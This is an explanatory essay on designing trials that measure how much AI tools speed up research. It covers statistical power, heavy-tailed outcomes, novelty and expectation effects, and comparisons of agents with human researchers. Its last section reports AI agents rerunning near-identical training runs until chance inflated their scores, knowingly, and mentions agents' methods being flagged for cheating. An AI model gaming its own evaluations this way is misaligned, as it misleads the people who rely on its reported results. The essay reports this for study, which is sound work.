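| Data on each team | Detectable with 20 teams | Detectable with 8 teams |
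|---|---|---|
| 1 month during the trial | 2.0x | 3.5x |
| 1 month before, 1 during | 1.8x | 3.1x |
| 6 months during | 1.7x | 2.6x |
| 6 months before, 6 during | 1.3x | 1.7x |

Output in the earlier months shows how productive each team usually is, and averaging over the later months evens out the good and bad ones. The benefit will be smaller if teams keep changing projects, because a team's output last autumn is then a poor predictor of its output this spring.

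Running a trial for more months also can't remove differences in how much the tool helps each team. If the effect varies between teams with a standard deviation of 0.5 log points, a trial with four treated teams can estimate the average effect for teams in general with a standard error no smaller than 0.25 log points, however long it runs.

A trial in Indian textile plants shows how much repeated measurement can help when the sample is small. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) tested the effect of management consulting with full data on only 20 plants in 17 firms. Fourteen plants received five months of consulting, while the six control plants received only the first month, in which the consultants diagnosed problems. Relative to the controls, quality defects in the treated plants fell by 32% and yarn inventories fell by 16%. The productivity gain was first estimated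 at 11% and revised to 17% in the published version.

Bloom and colleagues explain why so few plants were enough. They had about 100 weeks of data on each plant, taken straight from machine logs. Each plant had about 80 looms and 130 workers, so one broken machine or sick worker made little difference. The plants also made similar products with similar technology, and the consulting was intensive enough to have large effects.

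An AI company could match the intensity and perhaps the length of the records. But its teams are much smaller than a textile plant and do very different work, and no machine log records the value of a research finding.

### Exact tests and their lower limit

The formula for the minimum detectable effect assumes that averages are approximately normally distributed, which is doubtful with only a handful of teams. A permutation test avoids that assumption, as it does in a staggered rollout. Its p-value is the share of possible assignments that give a result at least as large as the observed one. Bloom and colleagues ran this test using all 12,376 ways to choose 11 treated firms out of 17. The fall in defects was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but the fall in inventories was not.

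With very few teams, the test can't reach significance. In an invented trial, three of six teams get the tool and complete 14, 16 and 20 experiments, while the others complete 7, 9 and 10. Of the 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, only the real assignment and its reverse give a difference this large in either direction, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. It would still be 0.10 if the treated teams had completed a thousand experiments each, because there would still be only 20 possible assignments.

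There are 70 ways to assign four of eight teams to treatment, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.029 and the next lowest is 0.057. The result is significant at the 5% level only if every treated team beats every control team.

Pairing similar teams before random assignment makes the estimate more precise but raises the lowest p-value the trial can produce. Six teams in three pairs allow only eight assignments, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.25. A staggered rollout in which six teams start in six different months allows 720 orders, so the lowest possible p-value is close to zero, but the trial still has only six teams' worth of information.

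### When a few results carry most of the value

The calculations so far use the logarithm of output, which keeps very large results from dominating, but the value of research may depend on those results. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of a breakthrough in a given quarter and AI raises it to 20%. In a trial with ten teams in each group, the teams without AI would have at least as many breakthroughs as the teams with it 38% of the time.

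Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, measured how unequal the value of ideas can be. They analysed nearly 1,500 experiments at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Each experiment tested a proposed change, and the average experiment had 19 million users. The main outcome was the share of searches in which people found what they wanted. Most changes made almost no difference, but the best one raised this share by 1.5%, about 24 standard deviations above the average change. A 1% gain is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Microsoft.

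In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability that an idea is worth more than x falls in proportion to x^(−α) when x is large. A lower α makes extreme values more common. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite, and the error in an average of n ideas shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/α)) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). The table assumes that value follows a Pareto distribution, the simplest kind.

| α | Value from the top 1% of ideas | Data needed to halve the error |
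|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 22% | 8 times as much |
| 1.2 | 46% | 64 times as much |

Azevedo and colleagues estimated an α of 1.15 for Bing's main outcome, which is even more extreme than the last row. Their estimates were close to 4 for two measures of long-run engagement, but these measures are so noisy that few changes have a detectable effect on them. Bing is also a mature product, and ideas for training AI models may have a different distribution. An AI company could check this by ranking its past improvements by how much compute they saved.

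Standard software can understate the uncertainty. Analysts often estimate it with the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and records how much the average varies. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) points out that the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when the variance is infinite. If a trial happens to contain no breakthrough, none of the resamples will contain one either, and the interval will be misleadingly narrow.

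When α is below 3, Azevedo and colleagues recommend many small experiments instead of a few large ones, because even a small experiment can detect a huge success. An AI company could follow this advice by trying ten ways of using coding agents, with two teams each, and keeping any that produces very large gains. That would help it find the best way to use agents, but would not give a good estimate of how much agents help on average.

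### What logs, medians and thresholds discard

Analysts usually deal with extreme results by choosing an outcome measure that is less sensitive to them. Each such measure misses a different kind of benefit. In the next example, nine out of ten teams without AI produce results worth 2, and the tenth has a breakthrough worth 82, so the mean is 10. The table shows three effects an AI tool could have.

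| Effect of the tool | Change in mean | Change in geometric mean (from logs) | Change in median | Share of teams above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the nine ordinary results | +18% | +87% | +100% | 10%, unchanged |
| Doubles the value of the breakthrough | +82% | +7% | 0% | 10%, unchanged |
| Produces a second breakthrough | +80% | +45% | 0% | rises to 20% |

A company that took logarithms of its results would rank the first tool highest, although it adds the least value. The other two tools don't change the median. Counting results above a success threshold would show the second breakthrough, but not the improvement in ordinary work or the difference between a result worth 82 and one worth 164.

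Taking logs also requires every result to be above zero. At Microsoft, programmers completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks, so Cui and colleagues avoided logs. In their data, the mean was below one pull request a week, but the highest count for one programmer in one week was 892, which is more likely to come from an automated batch of changes than from exceptional effort. Capping extreme values would remove any real breakthroughs along with the errors.

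The mean is the right measure of the company's research pace, but it is also the measure that a small trial estimates worst. The company could make the log result its main outcome, since a small trial has a reasonable chance of measuring that, and publish the mean beside it with a list of the largest results in each group.

### Precedents from advertising and software

Even a large experiment can give an imprecise answer when outcomes vary far more than the effect being measured. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomised advertising experiments with large US retailers and financial firms. In a typical campaign, an advertiser spent $0.14 per person and needed to raise sales by $0.35 per person to earn a 25% return. Sales averaged $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. An experiment with 200,000 people would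 miss a campaign this profitable 74% of the time, and a reliable answer would require about two million people. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for a campaign's return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

Research trials have far fewer participants, but the effects they are meant to detect may be much larger. The advertiser's $0.35 is 0.005 standard deviations, while a doubling of research output is 0.7 standard deviations in the example with σ = 1. A trial with 20 teams can therefore be worth running.

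Lewis and Rao also warn that a low-power trial that finds a significant effect usually exaggerates it. With 8 teams and one month of data, a positive result is significant only if the measured gain is at least 2.5x. If the true gain is 1.25x, every significant positive result will be at least twice as large. A company that publishes only its significant trials would report large effects even if its tools helped only a little.

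The three company trials of GitHub Copilot in the study by Cui and colleagues had thousands of programmers and still gave imprecise results.

| Company | Programmers | Increase in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | 27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | 320 | 18% | 19 points |
| Third company | 3,054 | 54% | 43 points |
| Combined | | 26% | 10 points |

The third company had the most programmers but the least precise result, because it assigned whole teams and its staggered rollout was short. The combined figure weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error, so the third company gets only 6% of the weight, while Accenture, with 320 programmers, gets 30%.

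Cui and colleagues also estimated Copilot's effect without random assignment, by following programmers before and after they adopted it. They found an increase of 6%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. This precision could mislead a company, because the standard error accounts for chance but not for bias from who chooses to adopt a tool and when. The same method gave an increase of 53% at Accenture and 8% at Microsoft, where the randomised comparisons gave 18% and 27% respectively.

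### How far a repeated trial might differ

A confidence interval also leaves out the differences between one trial and the next. A statistical reanalysis of METR's early-2025 trial, which found a 19% slowdown, asks what would happen if others ran similar trials with different people, projects and ways of measuring time. It treats each trial's result as a sum:

result = average effect over all such trials + deviation of this trial + sampling error

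A single trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so the reanalysis estimates this variation from collections of medical and economic trials. In those collections, results for the same treatment differ between trials by roughly 0.25 to 0.3 log points, which is three or four times the sampling error in METR's result. If trials of AI tools vary as much as the economic ones do, a new trial could plausibly find anything from tasks taking 2.8 times as long to tasks going 2.4 times as fast, even with the same AI models. The probability that AI slowed people down on average across all such trials is between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions.

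The borrowed figures are weak evidence about AI. The economic figures come from only six collections with 33 studies in total, and the effects of coding tools may not vary as much as those of medicines. Results would also vary much less in a close repetition with the same programmers. Still, the calculation is a good reason to be less confident than a company's published interval suggests when applying its result to another company, or even to a different department.

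### Getting more from a small trial

Pooling results from several companies can help make up for a shortage of teams, but it helps less if the tool's effect differs between companies. If five companies each ran a trial with 20 teams and one month of data, and the tool had the same effect everywhere, the 95% interval would run from the combined estimate divided by 1.23 to the estimate multiplied by 1.23. If the true effects differed between companies by 0.25 log points, the factor for AI companies in general would be about 1.5, because the estimate would be based on only five companies.

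Pooled results also depend on which trials are included. Accenture ran a second Copilot trial but abandoned it after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues left this trial out of their main estimate because its data were poor. A cautious analysis of the trial suggested a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including it lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

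Randomising within teams removes the differences between teams from the comparison. With 8 teams of ten, giving the tool to half the people in each team lowers the smallest detectable effect from 3.5x to about 1.8x. Randomising each person's tasks can be more precise still, and METR got its interval with only 16 programmers. However, the tool's effects can spill over between teammates, and task-level trials mostly measure time saved.

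When teams are scarce, assigning people within teams may be better despite the distortion from spillovers. Assigning people within the 8 teams has a standard error of 0.20 log points, against 0.37 for assigning whole teams. Its typical error is therefore smaller unless spillovers distort the result by more than about 0.32 log points, which is enough to make a true doubling look like a gain of 46%.

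Bayesian methods combine a trial's result with what people believed before it, and when the trial is small, the conclusion can depend mostly on those earlier beliefs. Suppose an 8-team trial finds an uplift of 3x. A sceptic who expected about 1.1x, and was fairly sure of it (a standard deviation of 0.15 log points), should move to about 1.3x. An enthusiast who expected 4x, with a standard deviation of 0.3 log points, should move only to about 3.6x. The company should therefore publish the estimate and its standard error, so that readers can combine them with their own expectations.

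*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes how a company that runs many experiments can use all the results to improve the estimate of each one. An AI company that ran a small trial with every new model might have a dozen results after a few years, which is enough to estimate roughly how large such effects tend to be but not how often a very large one occurs. *Scalable Semiparametric Inference* (Lopes, Taddy and Gardner, 2019) uses a separate Bayesian model for the extreme values in eBay's experiments, but eBay had data from hundreds of millions of users to fit it to.

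The best argument for a small trial is that current estimates of researcher uplift are so far apart. OpenAI's staff survey implies a figure somewhat below 1.67x, the median answer in Anthropic's poll was 4x, and Cotra infers about 10x for Anthropic. If a trial with 8 teams and one month of data measured 1.5x, its 95% interval would run from 0.6x to 3.7x. The company could not say whether the tool helped, but it would have strong evidence against 4x and 10x. With six months of data before the trial and six during it, the interval would be 1.03x to 2.2x with 8 teams, or 1.2x to 1.8x with 20.

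These intervals are calculated on a log scale, so they apply to a typical team's output. If AI helps mainly by producing an occasional breakthrough, the average uplift could be well above the top of the interval, and a trial of this size would probably end before any team had a breakthrough.

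## Novelty, learning and expectation in trials that cannot be blinded

Extending a trial from one month to six makes its estimate more precise, but it also changes what the trial measures, because an AI tool may help much more or much less in the sixth month of use than in the first. Participants also know whether they have the tool, since a research team would notice a dummy coding agent within minutes. In many drug trials, by contrast, patients can't tell the drug from a placebo, so both groups have the same expectations.

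### Four reasons to distrust an early result

People often put extra effort into work with a new tool. This novelty effect fades, so early estimates that include it are too high. Learning makes early estimates too low, because in the first weeks people spend time finding out what to delegate and get only part of the eventual benefit.

People who expect a tool to help may work faster or persist for longer, which makes the estimate of its effect too high. The estimate is also too high if the control group resents not having the tool and makes less effort, but too low if the group works harder to prove that it can keep up. Psychologists call this extra effort the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. METR has had trouble getting programmers to finish tasks without AI, which suggests that lower effort may now be the more likely reaction.

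*Position* (2026), a paper on why adopting AI may not raise productivity, describes learning with the formula

λ(τ) = 1 − e^(−ρτ)

Here τ is the time since someone adopted the tool, ρ is the person's learning rate, and λ is the share of the full benefit they have reached. Suppose a tool will eventually raise output by 30% and ρ is 0.11 a week. After two weeks, λ is 0.2, so the tool raises output by only 6%. The table adds invented figures for the other effects, in percentage points of a team's usual output.

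| | Week 2 | Week 12 | Week 26 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the tool so far | +6 | +22 | +28 | +30 |
| Time spent learning it | −20 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Novelty | +5 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expectation | +3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra effort by the control group | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured effect | −10 | +18 | +27 | +30 |

A company that stopped the trial in week two would conclude that the tool reduces output by 10%. The same effects could also make a useless tool appear to increase output. If such a tool took no time to learn, novelty and expectation would produce a measured gain of 8% in week two, or 12% if the control group did 4% less work than usual.

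### Gains that last and gains that fade

Studies of coding agents have found both patterns. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted throughout the four months of data, longer than one would expect from novelty alone. Because the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, the size of the gain is less certain than its persistence.

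*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have without Cursor, but the gain had disappeared after two months.

This pattern has a cause other than novelty, according to He, Miller and colleagues. The adopters' code became 41% more complex and triggered 30% more warnings from automatic checks. These increases persisted, and projects with more complex code or more warnings slowed down later. A company should count a slowdown caused by messy code because it results from using the tool, whereas it would want to exclude a temporary gain from enthusiasm. Some projects may also have adopted Cursor just as they began a busy period that would have ended anyway.

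### What people do when they only think they have AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectation by telling people that an AI is helping them when it isn't. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) did this with word puzzles. In the second experiment, 75 people each attempted 40 puzzles with no assistance and 40 with an AI that supposedly watched them through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. In fact, the puzzles were equally hard in both conditions.

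Participants expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved nearly the same share in both conditions, 61.2% with the AI and 60.8% without it, yet afterwards they still rated their performance with the AI more highly. People who expected a larger benefit from the AI tended to do better with it (a correlation of 0.28). This is weak evidence that expecting a benefit improves performance, because the researchers did not assign participants' expectations.

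*AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) did find a small effect on performance. In the study, 64 people identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, with a sham AI switched on for half of the trials. With it on, people responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and were right 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%. Half the participants had read that the AI made people slower and more stressed, but this warning did not remove the advantage. Lowering people's expectations may therefore be harder than raising them.

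Belief may not have caused the difference. Only 27 of the 64 said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the effect was no larger for them than for the sceptics. The effect was also only about 1%, in a task that took less than half an hour. Expectation could matter more over months of research, where people decide how hard to work and how soon to give up on an idea. But these experiments suggest that expectation distorts people's ratings of their own work much more than the work itself, so it is a better reason to distrust staff surveys than measured output.

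### The lighting experiments at Hawthorne

A Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that comes from being studied. The name comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the lighting for women who assembled telephone parts. According to the textbook account, output rose with every change, even when the light got dimmer.

Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the original data, which scholars had thought lost, and concluded that this account was "entirely fictional". The engineers had made every lighting change on a Monday, after the factory's day off. Output rose on those Mondays compared with the days before, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, mainly because the women produced so little on Saturdays. In the second year, the engineers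 changed the lighting in only one of the three rooms, and output rose in the others too.

Levitt and List did find some signs of a subtler effect. Output was 3% to 4% higher while experiments ran, but this difference vanished when they compared only days in the same room and month. An AI company could easily repeat the mistake in the textbook account if it introduced a tool at the start of a quarter and credited the tool with the usual rise in output.

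A control group also gives an AI company some protection from a true Hawthorne effect. If being studied raises everyone's output by 4%, the ratio between the two groups' output stays the same. The effect distorts the result only if one group feels more closely watched, for instance because managers keep visiting the teams with the new tool.

### Three weeks with Copilot at Microsoft

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial at Microsoft that recorded both engineers' beliefs and their activity. The 228 engineers in the study first answered a survey about AI coding tools. Those who had not used GitHub Copilot were then randomly assigned to start using it or to continue without it for three weeks. Everyone received a short diary form each day, and the company's systems recorded their work during the trial and the six weeks before it.

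| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| "I like using AI coding tools" (scale of 1 to 5) | Rose from 2.72 to 3.61 |
| "AI coding tools are useful" | Rose from 2.93 to 3.51 |
| Trust in AI coding tools | No significant change |
| Pull requests, code changes and time spent programming | No significant effect |

The engineers came to like the tool, but what they produced did not measurably change. The trial was too weak to show whether they had come to like a tool that did not help them. Only 106 people remained in the final analysis, of whom 35 had started using Copilot, 29 had gone without and 42 were existing users. Butler and colleagues calculated that their analysis had only a 6% chance of detecting the effect on code changes.

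They had also excluded people who did not follow their assignment. About a quarter of the control group had tried AI, and a quarter of the treatment group had never used it. Excluding them undid some of the benefit of random assignment, because engineers who ignore a new tool probably differ from those who ignore a ban.

Many in the treatment group had little chance to practise because they were on call, on holiday or in planning meetings. Butler and colleagues suspect that three weeks was too short, and cite research on another Microsoft assistant in which users reported being more productive after about 11 weeks. They suggest trials of six months to a year.

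The survey also shows why a study of beliefs needs a control group. Agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose from 4.22 to 4.46 among engineers with Copilot, but it rose almost as much in the control group, from 4.23 to 4.46. Without that comparison, the increase might have suggested that the tool gave engineers confidence.

### Alternating between AI and no AI

When each person works both with and without AI, randomizing the order cancels out the effect of practice, which can be larger than the effect under study. In the letter experiment by Kloft and colleagues, people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first, over three times the difference the sham AI made.

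Randomizing whether researchers work with AI first or second does not cancel the effect of using AI on later work without it. Suppose researchers complete 10 experiments a month without AI and 13 with it, and practice adds one in the second month. Researchers who had AI in the first month are also out of practice at working without it, so they complete two fewer in the second month than they otherwise would. Averaged over both orders, the trial would show AI adding four experiments a month, when it actually adds three.

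| | First month | Second month | AI minus no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 13 (AI) | 9 (no AI) | 4 |
| AI second | 10 (no AI) | 14 (AI) | 4 |

The trial finds a gain of 4, but the true gain is 3. If nobody had got out of practice, the differences would have been 2 and 4, which average 3. The company could use only the first month, when the difference is also 3, but it would need many more people.

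*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a drop of this kind in an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants who had asked an AI for help did worse after the researchers removed it. But they had chosen to ask, so they may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

### Skills that people lose and skills they never form

Two randomised trials suggest that people who use AI for unfamiliar work may never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

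The programmers with AI scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz and were not significantly faster at the tasks. The score gap was widest on questions about debugging, perhaps because the control group had run into more errors and had to fix them. Shen and Tamkin found from screen recordings that some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the AI. The four who had it write all the code were the fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes, but scored only 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of using the AI.

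*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who attempted data-science tasks outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT scored 49, 20 and 17 percentage points higher than the control group on the three tasks. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better or worse than the control group, so the trial gives no sign that they lost skills they already had.

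Both trials tested people within hours of their first attempt, so they can't show what months of AI use do to an experienced researcher. But they suggest a later delay that an early estimate would miss. A team that adopts a new library with AI may finish its first project sooner, then lose time months later when the AI gets stuck and nobody on the team can find the error.

### Models that change before their effect settles

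At the learning rate in the first example, people need 21 weeks to reach 90% of a tool's benefit. AI companies often release a new model sooner than that. Suppose a new model arrives every 12 weeks, each one could raise output by 30% once people had mastered it, and half of what people have learned carries over to the next. The gain would then swing between about 13% just after a release and 25% just before the next, averaging 20% and never reaching the full 30%.

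The company would never get the full 30% either, so 20% is the better figure for its actual pace of research. A trial can measure that average if it covers whole release cycles. Trials that always start on release day and last two weeks would produce a much lower figure.

A new generation of tools can also matter more than any amount of practice with the last. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which uses data on more than 100,000 programmers, estimates that code-completion tools raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones, although the number of projects rose by only 50%. Even a perfect long-run estimate for code completion would have been little use for predicting the effect of interactive agents. Companies also withdraw tools. Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' licences for Claude Code, one of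 the two agents that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied, soon after the four months their study covered.

### Measuring past the first weeks

The simplest remedy is a run-in period, in which the treatment group uses the tool for some weeks before the company starts counting output. In the first example, ignoring the first 11 weeks would replace a loss of 10% with a gain of at least 18%. The control group should not practise with the tool during the run-in, or the trial will measure what happens when people lose it. A run-in also helps when the control group keeps an older model, since everyone has had months of practice with the older model and none with the new one. But the model under test may be replaced before an 11-week run-in ends.

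An event-time plot shows the estimated effect for each week since a team got the tool, so the company does not have to decide in advance when learning ends. A rising line suggests learning, and a falling one suggests fading novelty or, as with Cursor, accumulating problems. A flat line is harder to interpret, because learning and fading novelty can cancel out. Each point uses only one week of data, so the line will be jagged if there are few teams.

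New model releases can also change the trend. He, Agarwal and colleagues studied a company that tried to double its output, and estimated separate effects for first adopting AI, accumulated use and model releases. To check that the release effects did not just reflect a general upward trend, they added a fake release in August 2025, a month without a real one, where they should have found no effect. An AI company could run the same check on its own records.

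### Hiding which model people have

A company can't hide from people whether they have AI, but it can try to hide which of two models they have. Both groups would use the same interface, with the model names removed and the response speeds matched. They would then have similar expectations, and the control group would have less to resent. Researchers at an AI company may still recognise a model by its style or its mistakes, so the company should ask them to guess which one they had. If 75 of 100 people guess correctly, and those who can't tell are right half the time, about 50 of the 100 could tell.

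The company should ask people early which model they think they have. Later, they may guess that they have the new model because their work has gone well, and a correct guess would then result from the model's benefit rather than a flaw in the trial.

Blinding can also hide part of that benefit. Someone who knows a model is better may give it harder work. Suppose a team completes 10 experiments with the old model and 12 with the new one when nobody knows which is which, but 13 when the team knows it has the new one. The measured gain is 20% in the blinded trial and 30% in the open one. The extra experiment could come from enthusiasm that will fade or from better delegation that will last. A company could find out by running both trials and following the open one for longer.

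Blinded grading works even when participants know their group, but it can't correct for how hard they worked.

Recording expectations takes almost no effort. Before the random assignment, the company would ask everyone how much they expect the tool to change their output, then later check whether the measured effect is larger among optimists. If the effect is no larger for them, expectation probably did not drive the result. A larger effect would not prove bias, because the optimists may have been right about how much they would gain. Asking beforehand matters because using a tool changes what people believe about it. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the consulting study, reports that consultants who had used ChatGPT became more confident that it could solve problems it could not in fact solve.

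## Defining the treatment when AI agents run the research

A trial has to specify what the treatment group receives. "Access to AI" used to mean code completion, which works much the same way for every programmer. It can now also mean one agent that carries out a task, or hundreds of agents that plan and run experiments on their own chips while a researcher checks on them once a day. Two AI companies could run equally careful trials of "access to AI" and get very different results because they tested different things.

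### One treatment with many versions

Writing a single Y(1) for each person assumes that the treatment is one well-defined thing. Statisticians call this assumption causal consistency. It means that if someone receives treatment a, we observe the outcome Y(a), however they came to receive it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses breastfeeding to illustrate the problem. Some mothers who start breastfeeding stop within three months, and some use other milk as well, so starting to breastfeed has no single effect on a baby's weight.

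In the next example, a control team completes 10 experiments a month, and each version of AI access has the same effect on every team that uses it. Only the share of teams using each version changes.

| Version | Experiments per month | Share of treated teams, spring | Share of treated teams, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 11 | 60% | 10% |
| One agent | 14 | 30% | 40% |
| A hundred agents with their own compute | 30 | 10% | 50% |

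The treated teams average 13.8 experiments in spring and 21.7 in autumn. The measured gain rises from 38% to 117%, although none of the versions has improved.

The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán showed in 2013 that an estimate covering several versions of a treatment can be interpreted as the effect of giving out those versions in the same mixture as in the trial. But a company that expects every team to run a hundred agents next year needs the effect of that version alone. Comparing teams within the treatment group won't provide that effect if the teams chose their own versions.

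The company could randomise the version as well. It would need a written protocol for each version, stating which model the agents use, how many agents there are, how much compute they get and when a person steps in.

The control condition also needs a definition, because the control group may have code completion, an older agent or no AI at all. In contrast, *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that a liver transplant has many versions because donor livers vary in quality, but not receiving a transplant has only one.

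### What changes when agents work alone

Once an agent carries out a whole study, the natural unit to randomise is a project or a research question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, so a trial that assigned only coding tasks would have recorded a success. But they made little progress on the research questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers.

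Researchers' hours also become a poor measure, because one person can supervise several agents at once. Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, or five working days, without agents. With agents, it takes 4 hours of supervision but ten working days, and the researcher runs five projects at the same time.

| Measure | Without agents | With agents | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours per project | 40 | 4 | 10 |
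| Working days until a project is finished | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Projects finished in ten working days | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |

The researcher spends only 20 of the 80 working hours on supervision, so the company has not yet reached the potential factor of 10. To reach it, the researcher would have to supervise 20 projects at once, and the company would need enough chips for all of them.

When agents run the research, the compute they use becomes part of the treatment. METR (2026) reported on six expensive runs in which agents tried to improve on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to four machines full of chips and probably used them inefficiently. To separate the effect of agents from that of extra chips, a company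 could give both groups the same number of chips or the same total budget. An equal budget lets the human teams spend the money they save by not using agents, so the two comparisons may have different winners.

Some projects are also feasible only with agents. An agent team can test 150 training methods in two days, but a human team without agents can't, so the human team's output is zero and the speedup is infinite. The company can avoid this by assigning both teams a goal instead of a plan. If the goal is to make a model less deceptive within a month, the human team can choose three promising methods and test those.

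### People alone, people with AI, and AI alone

Chan and colleagues propose comparing three kinds of team on the same AI research tasks: people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. They use three groups because a trial with two can't show whether people still add anything to the agents' work. The company would decide in advance how people and AI work together, for example whether people may redirect the agents or take over part of a task.

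Suppose people alone score 50 points, people with AI score 70, and agents alone score 60. Giving people AI adds 20 points, and giving the agents human help adds 10. If people with AI also scored 60, the company would gain nothing by involving people in such tasks. People with AI could even do worse than people alone or agents alone, as in METR's early-2025 trial, where AI slowed programmers down.

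Chan and colleagues list several limits. The tasks may not resemble real research, and results can depend on how the company sets up the agents. The gaps between groups also depend on how expert the people are, and results are hard to compare over time because a later trial would have different people. Long, ambiguous problems favour people working with AI, while well-defined work that agents can split up favours AI alone. A company could produce almost any ranking through its choice of tasks, so it should use a wide range.

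Recruiting experts is expensive, but Chan and colleagues point out that adding the AI-only group costs little when a human result already exists. *AI R&D Evaluation Report* introduced seven research tasks that give people and agents the same starting solution, the same kind of machine and the same scoring. A company could reuse the human results from tasks like these when it tests each new model.

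### Automated researchers against 28 people

Anthropic has published a study that compares AI working alone with people but has no group in which people and AI work together. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them and read each other's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Its score was based on how far it moved the model from its untrained result toward a perfect one on three to five benchmarks.

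Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these and tested them on the same models and benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The two sides did not get the same number of attempts. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and saw a score every time, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that picking the best of 150 noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. If repeated tests of one method vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about 8 points better than it is. Chance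 can't explain all of the gains, because the agents' methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen. However, that test did not include the human ideas.

The budgets differed less than the number of attempts did. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960 and use roughly 75 hours of chip time for training, while one researcher's eight hours would cost $1,200. A fairer trial would give researchers some of that chip time and let them improve their ideas over several days.

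### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval produced a much worse result for agents. In this test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one chip) and no internet access. The human result to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Many training methods use only whether an attempt succeeded, but this one also uses feedback, such as error messages, that explains why an attempt failed. Neither model had seen the self-distillation paper.

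Sol achieved at most 35% of the human method's gains, and 15% after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. In their own study, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, 26 of them for this same practice. A company that lets agents report their own results in a trial would count some of this noise as progress.

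Newer models were probably trained on data that included the paper, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, apparently from memory. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

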